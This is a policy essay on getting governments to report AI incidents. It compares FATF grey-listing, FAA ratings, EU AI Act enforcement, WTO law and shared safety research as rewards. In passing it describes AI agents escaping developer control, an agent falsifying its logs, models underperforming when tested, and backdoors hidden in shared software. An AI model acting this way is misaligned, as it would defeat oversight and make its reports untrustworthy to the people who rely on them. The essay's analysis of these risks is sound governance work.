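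FATF puts countries on its black list when they have serious weaknesses and aren't cooperating. It asks other governments to have their banks check dealings with these countries more carefully and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. In June 2026 FATF removed Algeria and Namibia from the grey list after successful visits and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina. That left 22 countries and territories on the grey list and North Korea, Iran and Myanmar on the black list, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

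Grey-listing doesn't formally restrict any transaction, but a country loses money because foreign banks find it expensive to check customers there and may drop them, and because investors may treat the listing as a sign of risk. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the loss using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries.

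Grey-listed countries often have other problems that could drive investors away, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of the listing from the effects of those problems. They had 2,842 possible control variables, too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a machine learning method, to select the variables that best predicted capital inflows and then those that best predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with a standard regression that held both sets constant.

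They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time a country was grey-listed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. The estimate ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on how many quarters before and after the announcement they counted. However, it is based on only 28 grey-listed countries, whose listings make up about 0.7% of the observations. Inflows recovered somewhat after the initial drop.

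*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a later working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by only 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Kida and Paetzold's main estimate, also measured against quarterly GDP, is roughly three to six times as large.

The two studies partly measure different things. Banks can see a listing coming during the evaluation and may pull back early. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude this early effect and measure only what formal listing adds. When Kida and Paetzold counted only one quarter on either side of the announcement, their confidence interval extended down to 1.5% and overlapped with the later estimates. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to the effect of the public announcement, but a country could expect to lose more over the whole process.

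Morris and colleagues studied 173 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that FATF listing went along with worse results on several economic measures, especially from 2008 to 2015. After 2016, some of the associations were positive, including with stock market value. They suggest this may be because FATF changed the grey list in 2016 to include only countries that had committed to an action plan. Investors may now read a listing partly as a sign that reform is coming.

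Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after countries left the grey list, probably because banks don't quickly rebuild relationships they have ended. The grey list therefore only partly passes the restoration test.

FATF's lists have persuaded many governments to change their laws. FATF named 23 countries and territories in its first programme, which began in 2000, and had removed all of them by October 2006. Morris and colleagues note that governments have used the prospect of economic harm to overcome domestic opposition to reform, and that for many years the evidence of that harm was largely anecdotal. A minister who expects listing to do disastrous harm may act even if the actual harm would be modest.

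It is much less clear whether any of this reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results are about financial pressure and don't show that crime falls. They also report an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while harming their economies. A country can pass the required law and open a financial intelligence office but investigate almost nobody. FATF's own reforms suggest that changing the laws was not enough. It added the outcome ratings in 2013, which made it harder to do well on laws alone, and its latest round of evaluations puts more emphasis on results.

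### What these systems can see

| | Ozone trade ban | US aviation ratings | Money-laundering lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | Ratification, or proven compliance | An aviation authority's laws, staff and procedures | Laws and, since 2013, results |
| Who judges | The members together | The US regulator | Other governments, through FATF |
| What a country loses | Trade with members in the chemicals and some products | New US flights and codesharing | Some foreign capital, as banks and investors pull back |
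| How it gets access back | Ratifies, or proves that it complies | Corrects its faults and satisfies the FAA | Completes an action plan and passes a visit |

AI incident reporting most resembles money laundering control, because in both the conduct that matters is hidden. Anyone can see whether a country has ratified a treaty, and aviation inspectors can count a country's qualified staff and read its regulations. Assessors could also check whether a government is able to report AI incidents, which would be useful because so few countries have working arrangements. It would be much harder to check whether the government had reported every incident.

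Inspections might uncover a few hidden incidents. The FAA checks how a foreign authority resolves safety problems, and an inspector who reviewed an AI regulator's files the same way might find an incident the government hadn't shared. A government determined to hide an incident would probably keep the file elsewhere.

The Montreal Protocol has also had a hidden violation. In 2018, scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising for about five years, although countries had declared almost no production. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The protocol's trade ban applies only to non-members, so it could not be used against China. Emissions fell after the scientists published their findings and Chinese authorities acted against illegal production. Public exposure seems to have helped without any trade penalty,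 but it depended on being able to detect the chemical from a distance.

The market also has to be important to the country in question. Mexico's airlines depended heavily on flights to the United States, while Thailand's had stopped flying there. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise found that grey-listing reduced inflows most in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. North Korea and Iran were already on the black list in early 2021 and still on it in June 2026. Financial pressure, like chip controls, gives a country little reason to comply once it is largely cut off and expects to remain so.

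Safety ratings are harder to trust when the rater has a commercial interest in the result. The FAA makes its ratings easier to trust by using international standards, publishing its checklist and hearing the other government before it decides. But American airlines can gain passengers when it downgrades a competitor's country, and the FAA belongs to the US Department of Transportation, which also defends those airlines' commercial interests. In *Order 2025-7-12* (2025), the department argued that Mexico's treatment of American airlines had distorted the market, and it objected to letting Delta and Aeromexico continue their joint venture with immunity from antitrust law. That dispute was separate from the safety ratings and doesn't show that commerce influenced the FAA's 2021 downgrade of Mexico, but a Mexican official could reasonably wonder whether it did.

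FATF's reviews depend less on one country, but they weren't always even-handed. Morris and colleagues write that a few key members led the first listings, without fully assessing each country and with little initial regard for what it could afford. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank became involved after political and economic objections, and more countries later took part in the reviews. An AI regime would start with a worse version of this problem if American officials alone decided whether China had reported honestly, because the two countries are direct competitors.

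There is also little evidence of how these systems work on great powers. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) rated China Category 1, and Kida and Paetzold left China out of their study because of its size and other unusual features. Russia is a partial exception. FATF put it on its first list in 2000 and had taken it off by October 2006, so Russia at least did enough to satisfy FATF. But Russia wasn't on the black list in June 2026, even though FATF had suspended its membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine. Blacklisting a major economy would hurt many of the governments that have to agree to it. These cases give little idea of what Beijing or Washington would do if it stood to lose a valuable market for hiding an AI incident.

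## Which AI markets could be made conditional, and for whom that matters

Before a government can make market access depend on incident reporting, it has to decide whether to judge countries, companies or individual AI models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for judging countries. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), similar to the bodies that set international rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. The IAIO would write minimum safety standards for civilian AI and certify each country that has put them into law and can enforce them.

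Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and AI models to those countries. Each government would still regulate its own companies, so an American laboratory wouldn't have to open its systems to international inspectors who might pass its secrets to rivals. A small country without an AI regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

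Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible set of standards, that countries license AI developers, large data centres, and models that take more than a set amount of computing to train. A reporting regime could add a standard requiring certified countries to have a law making developers report AI incidents, and requiring their governments to pass the reports on to other members.

Members of such a scheme would normally be tempted to leave enforcement to each other. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues propose making the import ban a condition of certification. A country that kept buying AI products from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so punishment would follow unless members agreed to stop it. They concede that this would make the agreement harder to launch. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

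The import ban also looks harder to apply than it did in 2023. Suppose engineers at a Vietnamese phone maker use an uncertified country's AI model to write some of the phone's software. A customs officer can't tell that by inspecting the phone, and the company may not have kept a record. A ban on AI services and on products that run an AI model would be more practical than one covering every product designed with AI.

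A bigger difficulty is starting without the United States. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with a few major players. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American AI, and few governments would do that for the sake of incident reports.

Later proposals use other levers. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on chips instead of AI products. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes certifying models. A neutral body would set tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would apply them to every model, wherever it came from. This is easier to run than certifying countries, but a model can pass every test while its home government hides an incident involving another model. To influence that government, members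 would have to judge the country as well as its models.

### What a government can block

A *closed* model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. A regulator can order the developer to stop serving customers in the regulator's country and fine the developer if it doesn't. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once a company in Berlin has downloaded them, it can use the model for years without contacting the developer and give copies to others.

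| What the government makes conditional | Effect on a closed model | Effect on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of AI services and products | Stops lawful sales | Stops paid services, but not private use of a downloaded copy |
| Cloud hosting and model libraries | Stops local hosting; the developer may still serve users from abroad | Makes new copies harder to get and large-scale use harder to arrange |
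| App stores | Removes the app; the website may still work | Removes the app only |
| Public procurement | Ends use by government agencies | Ends use by government agencies, if suppliers disclose which models they use |

App stores are a convenient place to apply rules because few companies run them. When a European Union ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, the European Commission immediately asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from users, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app over transfers of personal data to China. Removing the app would not have stopped people from downloading DeepSeek's models.

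MacCarthy proposes regulating the distributors of open-weight models. Cloud providers and the websites GitHub and Hugging Face would have to make sure that a foreign open-weight model had passed American safety tests before hosting it. This would affect many businesses, because large models need expensive hardware that companies often rent. But it wouldn't remove existing copies, and people could still download the model from a host in another country.

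Government purchasing rules can go further and cover the models used in a product. The American order against DeepSeek covers third-party products and services developed with its models, according to the official notice in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. A supplier that runs a DeepSeek model inside its own software would therefore break the rule, though an agency might struggle to notice if the supplier didn't disclose it.

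A penalty can work without stopping every copy, as long as the country that hid the incident loses something it values. Open-weight models also make this harder, because a developer earns little or nothing from free downloads. Blocking them barely reduces its income, while businesses in the country that blocks them lose a cheap product. A hosting ban might still matter to the Chinese government. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China has focused on open models to embed them widely in technology at home and abroad, and a ban would hurt that ambition.

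Chinese models may become easier to block. MacCarthy says China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. A foreign regulator could cut off a closed Chinese service much as it could an American one. But Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that Beijing also proposed restrictions on exporting certain advanced models in October 2026. A government that limits AI exports for security reasons is evidently willing to give up some foreign sales, so the threat of losing more may have little effect on it.

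### Where American and Chinese models compete

The United States has closed much of its government market to Chinese AI. In late July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, and it made the order public on 19 October. The order covers departments including Treasury, State and Justice, but not the Department of Defense, which according to MacCarthy already banned Chinese models from its systems.

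American businesses can still use Chinese models, and many do. MacCarthy cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in a customer service application. MacCarthy also lists the search company Perplexity, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey as users of Chinese models, and Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* adds the data company Snowflake.

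The OpenRouter figure probably overstates Chinese developers' share of the whole American market, because it leaves out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It still shows that the private market is far from closed to Chinese models. Closing it would at first hurt American companies more than Chinese developers, because a business running a downloaded copy of Qwen on American servers may pay Alibaba nothing.

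China officially has no access to American models that could be withdrawn. MacCarthy reports that Beijing has approved none of these models and that American developers don't allow access from China. Chinese researchers and company experts reach them through proxies in other countries. The authorities had quietly tolerated this, but by July 2026 officials had started telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that could let Americans monitor users.

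American and Chinese developers can both sell in the European Union if they follow its AI Act, so the EU is the clearest example of a large market that both countries could lose access to.

South-East Asia and the Gulf are also open to both American and Chinese AI companies, but few figures on their markets are public. China Focus reports that Chinese laboratories are selling access to their models in South-East Asia and the Middle East, but gives no sales figures. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its South-East Asian language model, SEA-LION, on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025.

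| Market | Chinese models | American models | What either country could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Civilian agencies can't use DeepSeek; private use is widespread | Home market | China: influence and some paid use |
| China | Home market | None approved; some use through proxies | United States: very little |
| European Union | Available under the AI Act | Available under the AI Act | Both: paid sales and influence |
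| South-East Asia and the Gulf | Sold as a service and built into local models | Available, with American-backed data centres in some countries | Both: growing markets, of uncertain size |

These third markets offer more leverage than the two home markets because each side has a competitor ready to take its customers. If Malaysia suspended Chinese AI services after a concealed incident, American companies would replace them, and Beijing would lose ground to its main rival. The competition also makes the suspension less harmful to Malaysia, which would still have good AI models to use.

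Competition doesn't help with models that a country has already built on. Singapore could stop buying services from Alibaba, but scrapping a language model it already runs would hurt only Singapore. A small market acting alone wouldn't frighten either government. Several small markets would have to suspend the same country's products together, and each would be tempted to wait for the others to act first.

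### Reopening as the reward

If the American and Chinese markets are already largely closed to each other, perhaps opening them could be the reward. Part of the case for this comes from MacCarthy, who argues that without security guarantees, each country will keep moving towards a ban on the other's models, and that testing against shared standards would let companies compete on merit. China could adopt a similar testing system or rely on the American one.

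He and Schonander argue that the US–China AI dialogue shouldn't include a bargain in which either country opens its market in return for incident reports. They would keep both open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo's view that giving China the latest American models is now "politically radioactive" in Washington.

Incident reports would also do little to address the reasons each government has given for its restrictions. Homeland Security objected that DeepSeek could transfer sensitive data to China and that its models might contain malware. Even if the Chinese government reported every AI incident within a day, that would not satisfy either objection. Beijing's complaint about Anthropic concerned surveillance, which incident reports would also do little to address.

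Reporting might still help readmit a single suspended model. Suppose the United States suspended a Chinese model because it had escaped its developer's control. A full report on the cause, followed by independent tests of the repair, would be a sensible condition for letting the model back in. A foreign government could set the same condition for an American model it had suspended. This would reward disclosure of a particular failure without requiring either government to trust the other's technology in general.

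### What the European Union can already do

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of a large market that ties AI sales to incident reporting. Its reporting duty covers the most capable open-weight models as well as closed ones. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

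The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and any company with sales below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. A developer that gives its models away might have small sales but many users, and losing the right to offer its models in Europe could worry it more than the fine.

The Commission can also demand evidence. *Global AI Governance Overview*, a 2025 survey of AI regulation, explains that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office, on request, documents describing a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures. Companies must keep these documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The documents would help an investigator judge whether an incident report was complete.

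The summer's incidents were the Commission's first serious test. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on their safety measures, outside testing and monitoring.

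The companies had been reporting incidents, but their reports were incomplete. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

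So the law has produced some reports, though it's unclear why others were missing. The companies may have hidden incidents, failed to notice them, or decided that the Act didn't require a report. Lawyers dispute what the Act covers. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some argue that it covers only models already on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

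Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, the Act would not require developers to report near misses in which they stopped an agent before it escaped.

By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. It has therefore not yet shown that it will restrict a leading American model over an incident, and developers may doubt that it would.

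The Act also binds companies but not their governments. If the US or Chinese government learned of an incident and told nobody, none of that country's companies would lose European customers as a result.

This lets the Commission get a report from an American developer without asking the US government. The Commission could then pass the report on, because the Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The route is less reliable for Chinese companies. China's Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a company that obeyed it could break European law.

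To influence governments, the EU would have to add a condition that applies to countries, perhaps by giving companies faster approval if their home government shared incident reports. The condition would probably not cover military incidents. The AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security use, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in many of the countries it covers. Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI.

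### Who could press Washington

Most proposals for using market access aim to get China to cooperate. American laboratories also have incidents to report, and no country can threaten the United States with the loss of advanced chips. The EU is the most likely source of pressure because it has a large market, a reporting law and some record of acting against both American and Chinese companies.

That record comes from another law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The Commission has used it to fine the Chinese retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million) and the social network X (€120 million), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. These are the only companies it has fined since it began policing platforms under the Act in April 2023, although it has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases. A developer deciding whether to hide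 an incident might reasonably expect any penalty to be years away.

Restricting access to its market would also hurt Europe, whose companies use American AI models and cloud services and whose data centres need American chips. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. Even if the US can no longer use chips to influence China, the threat of withholding them might still discourage the EU from pressing the US to report incidents.

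A group of countries would be harder to intimidate than a single one. If the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states all required developers to report the same incidents on the same form, an American company would have to build the reporting system anyway. It might then prefer a single federal rule at home to a patchwork of foreign ones, and lobby for it.

Something similar happened with privacy. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep their access to the European market, and that the EU's data protection law affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. But the United States still has no comparable federal privacy law, which suggests that access to foreign markets can change how American companies behave without changing federal policy. Making access conditional on incident reporting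 is therefore more likely to produce reports from companies such as OpenAI than from the US government.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how governments can use market access. Trager and colleagues think the import ban they propose would probably be lawful, but they acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. The answer depends first on whether an AI product is a good or a service.

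A robot with an AI model inside is a good, so it falls under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which generally forbids import bans and treating one member's goods worse than another's. A chatbot used over the internet is more likely to be a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) requires a government to open only the sectors it listed in its commitments. A downloaded file of model parameters could be either a good or a service.

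Old trade commitments can cover new technology. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its market to foreign online gambling through a commitment on recreational services, though American officials said they had never meant to. A government that signed up to free trade in computer services in the 1990s might also have made commitments that cover AI.

Both agreements allow exceptions for measures that are necessary to protect life or health. Trager and colleagues describe four things that WTO judges consider:

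- how important the public interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to it;
- how severely the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They expect AI safety rules to do well on the first, and on the others if the rules follow international standards and actually reduce risk. A ban over missing incident reports would be harder to defend than a ban on a dangerous model. If China failed to report one laboratory's accident and Germany banned every Chinese AI service in response, China could point out that most of those services had nothing to do with the accident. It could also argue that Germany should have tested the services or suspended only that laboratory's. Suspending only that laboratory's services would be much safer legally.

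The closest precedent for making market access depend on a country's conduct is a 1989 US law. It banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless officials certified that the exporting country protected turtles about as well as the United States did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify such a ban but ruled against the way American officials had applied it. They had insisted on essentially the same methods everywhere and given some countries much less time than others to adapt. They had also negotiated seriously with only some exporters and denied certification without a fair hearing. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and offered talks to the complaining countries. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in 2001, even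 though the talks had not yet produced an agreement.

These Shrimp-Turtle rulings suggest that a government can lawfully make imports depend on the exporting country's policies if it applies the condition fairly. For AI, it would have to accept a foreign reporting system that worked as well as its own, even if it looked very different. It would also need to negotiate with every affected country and explain its decisions.

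The precedent isn't perfect. The American ban relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which is easier to satisfy than the "necessary" test for protecting life or health. The judges also noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, whereas an AI accident confined to a laboratory in Hangzhou has a weaker connection to the country imposing the ban.

Trade law also supports using international standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, requires members to base their technical rules on them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a similar requirement in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and says that South-East Asian countries are developing an agreement to harmonise their AI policies. An agreed international standard for incident reporting would therefore strengthen the legal case for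 every country that adopted it.

Governments can also invoke national security. GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that WTO panels can check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. A late incident report almost certainly wouldn't qualify as an emergency, though an AI agent's attack on hospitals in another country might.

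The steel cases stopped when the United States appealed the rulings. It has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, leaving the body with too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses the first ruling can therefore appeal and leave the case unfinished. China and the EU, but not the United States, have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals, so a dispute between China and the EU could still end in a binding decision.

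In practice, WTO law would constrain EU conditions on Chinese AI more than EU conditions on American AI. It would also protect the EU less against unlawful retaliation by Washington than by Beijing.

### Retaliation and disguised protectionism

China's response to the DeepSeek order gives some idea of the reaction a market penalty would provoke. A day after the order became public, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke it and threatened to "take all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The ministry also said the order disregarded understandings between the two leaders. By urging the United States to make full use of the AI dialogue, it brought the forum for AI risks into a dispute about government purchasing.

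The dispute didn't end that forum, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen a month later. But DeepSeek earns little from American civilian agencies, so China had little reason to escalate. China would have much more reason to if a dozen countries suspended all Chinese AI services, and its control of rare earths would let it hurt most of those countries.

Members could limit retaliation by starting with small penalties, announced in advance and lifted on a known condition. Beijing or Washington would then have less reason to see a suspension as the start of a trade war. Acting as a group would also help, because a country can retaliate against one small market far more easily than against ten at once. These steps would not stop a great power determined to retaliate, so members that relied on market access would have to accept some losses when they used the threat.

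Accusations of protectionism are harder to deal with, because they may be true. MacCarthy warns that American policymakers might welcome a ban on Chinese models as a way to protect American AI companies, just as tariffs keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. The DeepSeek order raises the same suspicion. It cites the risk of sending data to China, but it also covers copies of the model running on an American company's own servers, where that risk doesn't apply. Homeland Security's other concern, hidden malware, could justify covering those copies, but a Chinese official has little reason to believe that explanation.

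Trump similarly accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission can partly answer this by pointing to its fines on AliExpress and Temu, which were both larger than its fine on X. Its answer would be stronger if it held European developers such as Mistral to the same reporting duties and published its reasons whenever it restricted a model.

An independent certifier like the IAIO would help, because it would keep a competitor's government from deciding who had broken the rules. Equal treatment matters even more, because Washington would have a poor case for excluding Chinese products over unreported incidents as long as no federal law required American developers to report their own.

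## Access to joint safety research as a reward

Members of a reporting regime could also reward honest reporting with *research access*, meaning access to safety findings, tests, tools, staff exchanges or facilities that outsiders don't get. Withdrawing it doesn't deprive customers at home of any product, so it is less likely than a market ban to start a trade dispute. But much of this research protects everyone, so a member that withholds it also puts itself at risk.

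### What members could share

Analyses of reported incidents explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. More than 20 leaders and experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among ways of improving AI security. They were thinking of companies and their own governments, but a lesson about a flawed AI agent is just as useful abroad. The United States may soon have more of these analyses to offer, because in October 2026 Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

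Test methods range from published question sets to unpublished techniques for getting a model to do its best at a dangerous task. Testers need those techniques because a model that seems harmless may only be performing below its ability. The techniques can also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built this technique into their systems.

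Safeguards are methods for keeping a model under control, such as software that watches an agent and stops it when it exceeds its permissions. In a joint testing exercise, several countries' institutes examine the same model and compare results, as the British and American institutes did with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Members could also let each other's researchers study the internal workings of a model or use computing power for large experiments. The most ambitious option is a shared laboratory. Commercial or defensive use of the models is a separate reward.

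| What members share | Can they withhold it? | Does withholding it hurt them? | Does it make AI more capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses of incidents | Yes, until someone publishes or leaks them | A lot, if the same accident could cross borders | Rarely, though they can help attackers |
| Test methods | Only the unpublished ones | Somewhat, because outsiders test their models less well | Sometimes |
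| Safeguards | Until someone publishes or copies them | A lot | Sometimes |
| Joint testing exercises | Yes | A little, because they learn less about the excluded country's methods | A little, if testers share techniques |
| Researcher access to models and computing power | Yes, at any time | A little, because fewer people look for flaws | Often |
| Shared laboratory | Yes | It depends what the excluded country contributed | Often, if the laboratory trains large models |

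### Why the threat is hard to believe

Suppose the United States finds that China hid an incident and stops sharing safety research with China. A month later, American researchers work out why a common type of AI agent, which Chinese developers also use, falsifies its logs. American officials have to choose between keeping up the punishment and sharing the finding to prevent an accident that could reach American networks. Beijing can guess that they will share it, so it has little reason to fear the punishment.

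The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) would give up the threat of withholding safety research. The Washington think tank wants both countries to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control of AI models. It argues that these techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, because a country that keeps a good one to itself raises the chance that another will build an AI system nobody can control. It suggests that the United States might publish some safety practices even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese developers could then build them into open-weight models used worldwide.

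There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

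The case for publishing is convincing when a finding would prevent accidents that could spread. But publishing also gives those findings to countries that don't report their own incidents. A compromise would be to publish the basic findings and give members early notice, fuller detail and a part in joint projects.

Microsoft similarly tells selected security companies about flaws in its software before it publishes the fixes, so that their products can protect customers straight away. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking this information. In 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that make them report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those companies now get a general description when the fixes come out. Customers everywhere still get the fixes,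 so the restriction does Microsoft little harm.

Early notice of an AI flaw would work in much the same way, but only for a short time. Members can't leave outsiders exposed for a year without risking the accident they want to prevent, and a head start of a few weeks may not be worth the embarrassment of reporting an incident. Detailed information is worth more than early notice. A member might receive the logs of an escaped agent and a working copy of the test that reproduces its behaviour, while outsiders get a two-page summary. A good laboratory could rebuild the test from the summary, but this might take months. Joint projects are the easiest to reserve for members, because a country that didn't take part has no access to the results until someone publishes them.

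This reward shrinks as members publish more of their research. In the earlier invented example, a benefit of 5 a year was enough to make a country report an incident, even though hiding it would have saved 12. Suppose that benefit consists entirely of research, and members publish findings that account for half its value. Membership now gives the country only 2.5 a year that it couldn't get outside, and reporting costs it 2 a year. Its expected loss from hiding the incident falls from 13.5 to 2.25, which is less than the 12 it saves, so it hides the incident.

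As less of the research stays secret, a country's net gain from access shrinks proportionally faster than the secret part, because the burden of reporting stays the same. If members also publish what safety requires, research access alone is unlikely to persuade a country to report, though it could add to another kind of reward.

### When safety research makes a rival more capable

American officials may also refuse to share research because it would help Chinese developers catch up. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as a safety method but also made chatbots much more useful.

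Sheehan (2026) thinks the US and Chinese governments can manage the risks of joint safety research by sharing only techniques that improve safety far more than capability. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, he writes that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. When a technical exchange seems too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

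This rule is sensible but hard to apply. There is no agreed unit for measuring how safe a model is, so the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether a technique improves safety by 25% and capability by 2%, or safety by 5% and capability by 10%. The acceptable gain in capability also depends on what the capability is for. A 2% improvement in designing pathogens might be unacceptable, even though nobody would worry about the same improvement in writing emails. Even pure control methods have military uses, because a commander wants an AI agent that does exactly what it is told.

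Bucknall and colleagues look at the subject of the research instead. They consider four risks of working with a rival:

- the work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere;
- it could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it;
- it could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure;
- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

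They conclude that verification and shared protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than evaluations or shared infrastructure, though they don't rule out either of those. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, ideally without learning anything else. Protocols are written rules and good practices, including a common definition of an AI incident and agreement on what to report to whom. Evaluations are riskier because they can involve sensitive knowledge of cyberattacks or techniques that raise a model's performance. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is also riskier because it can serve almost any purpose.

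The safest subjects for joint research make weak rewards. Protocols are safe to work on together because they mostly write down what all sides already know. A country shut out of the drafting would lose some influence over the rules, and governments and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests, as Bucknall and colleagues note. But the country could still follow the protocol once members published it.

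Verification research is more valuable, and it could make hidden incidents easier to find. For example, an auditor might be able to check that a developer hadn't altered its logs without reading everything in them. That would help a regime a great deal, but a government that intends to hide incidents won't see it as a reward. The results would also be hard to limit to members. A partner could secretly build in a weakness that lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws. Every country could then use the tools, whether it reports or not.

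Sheehan also warns against letting China offer to do more on safety in return for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted effort won't solve such a difficult problem. The same concern would apply if the reward were research access. It applies less to incident reports, since others can learn about a flaw even from a grudging report, provided it is true.

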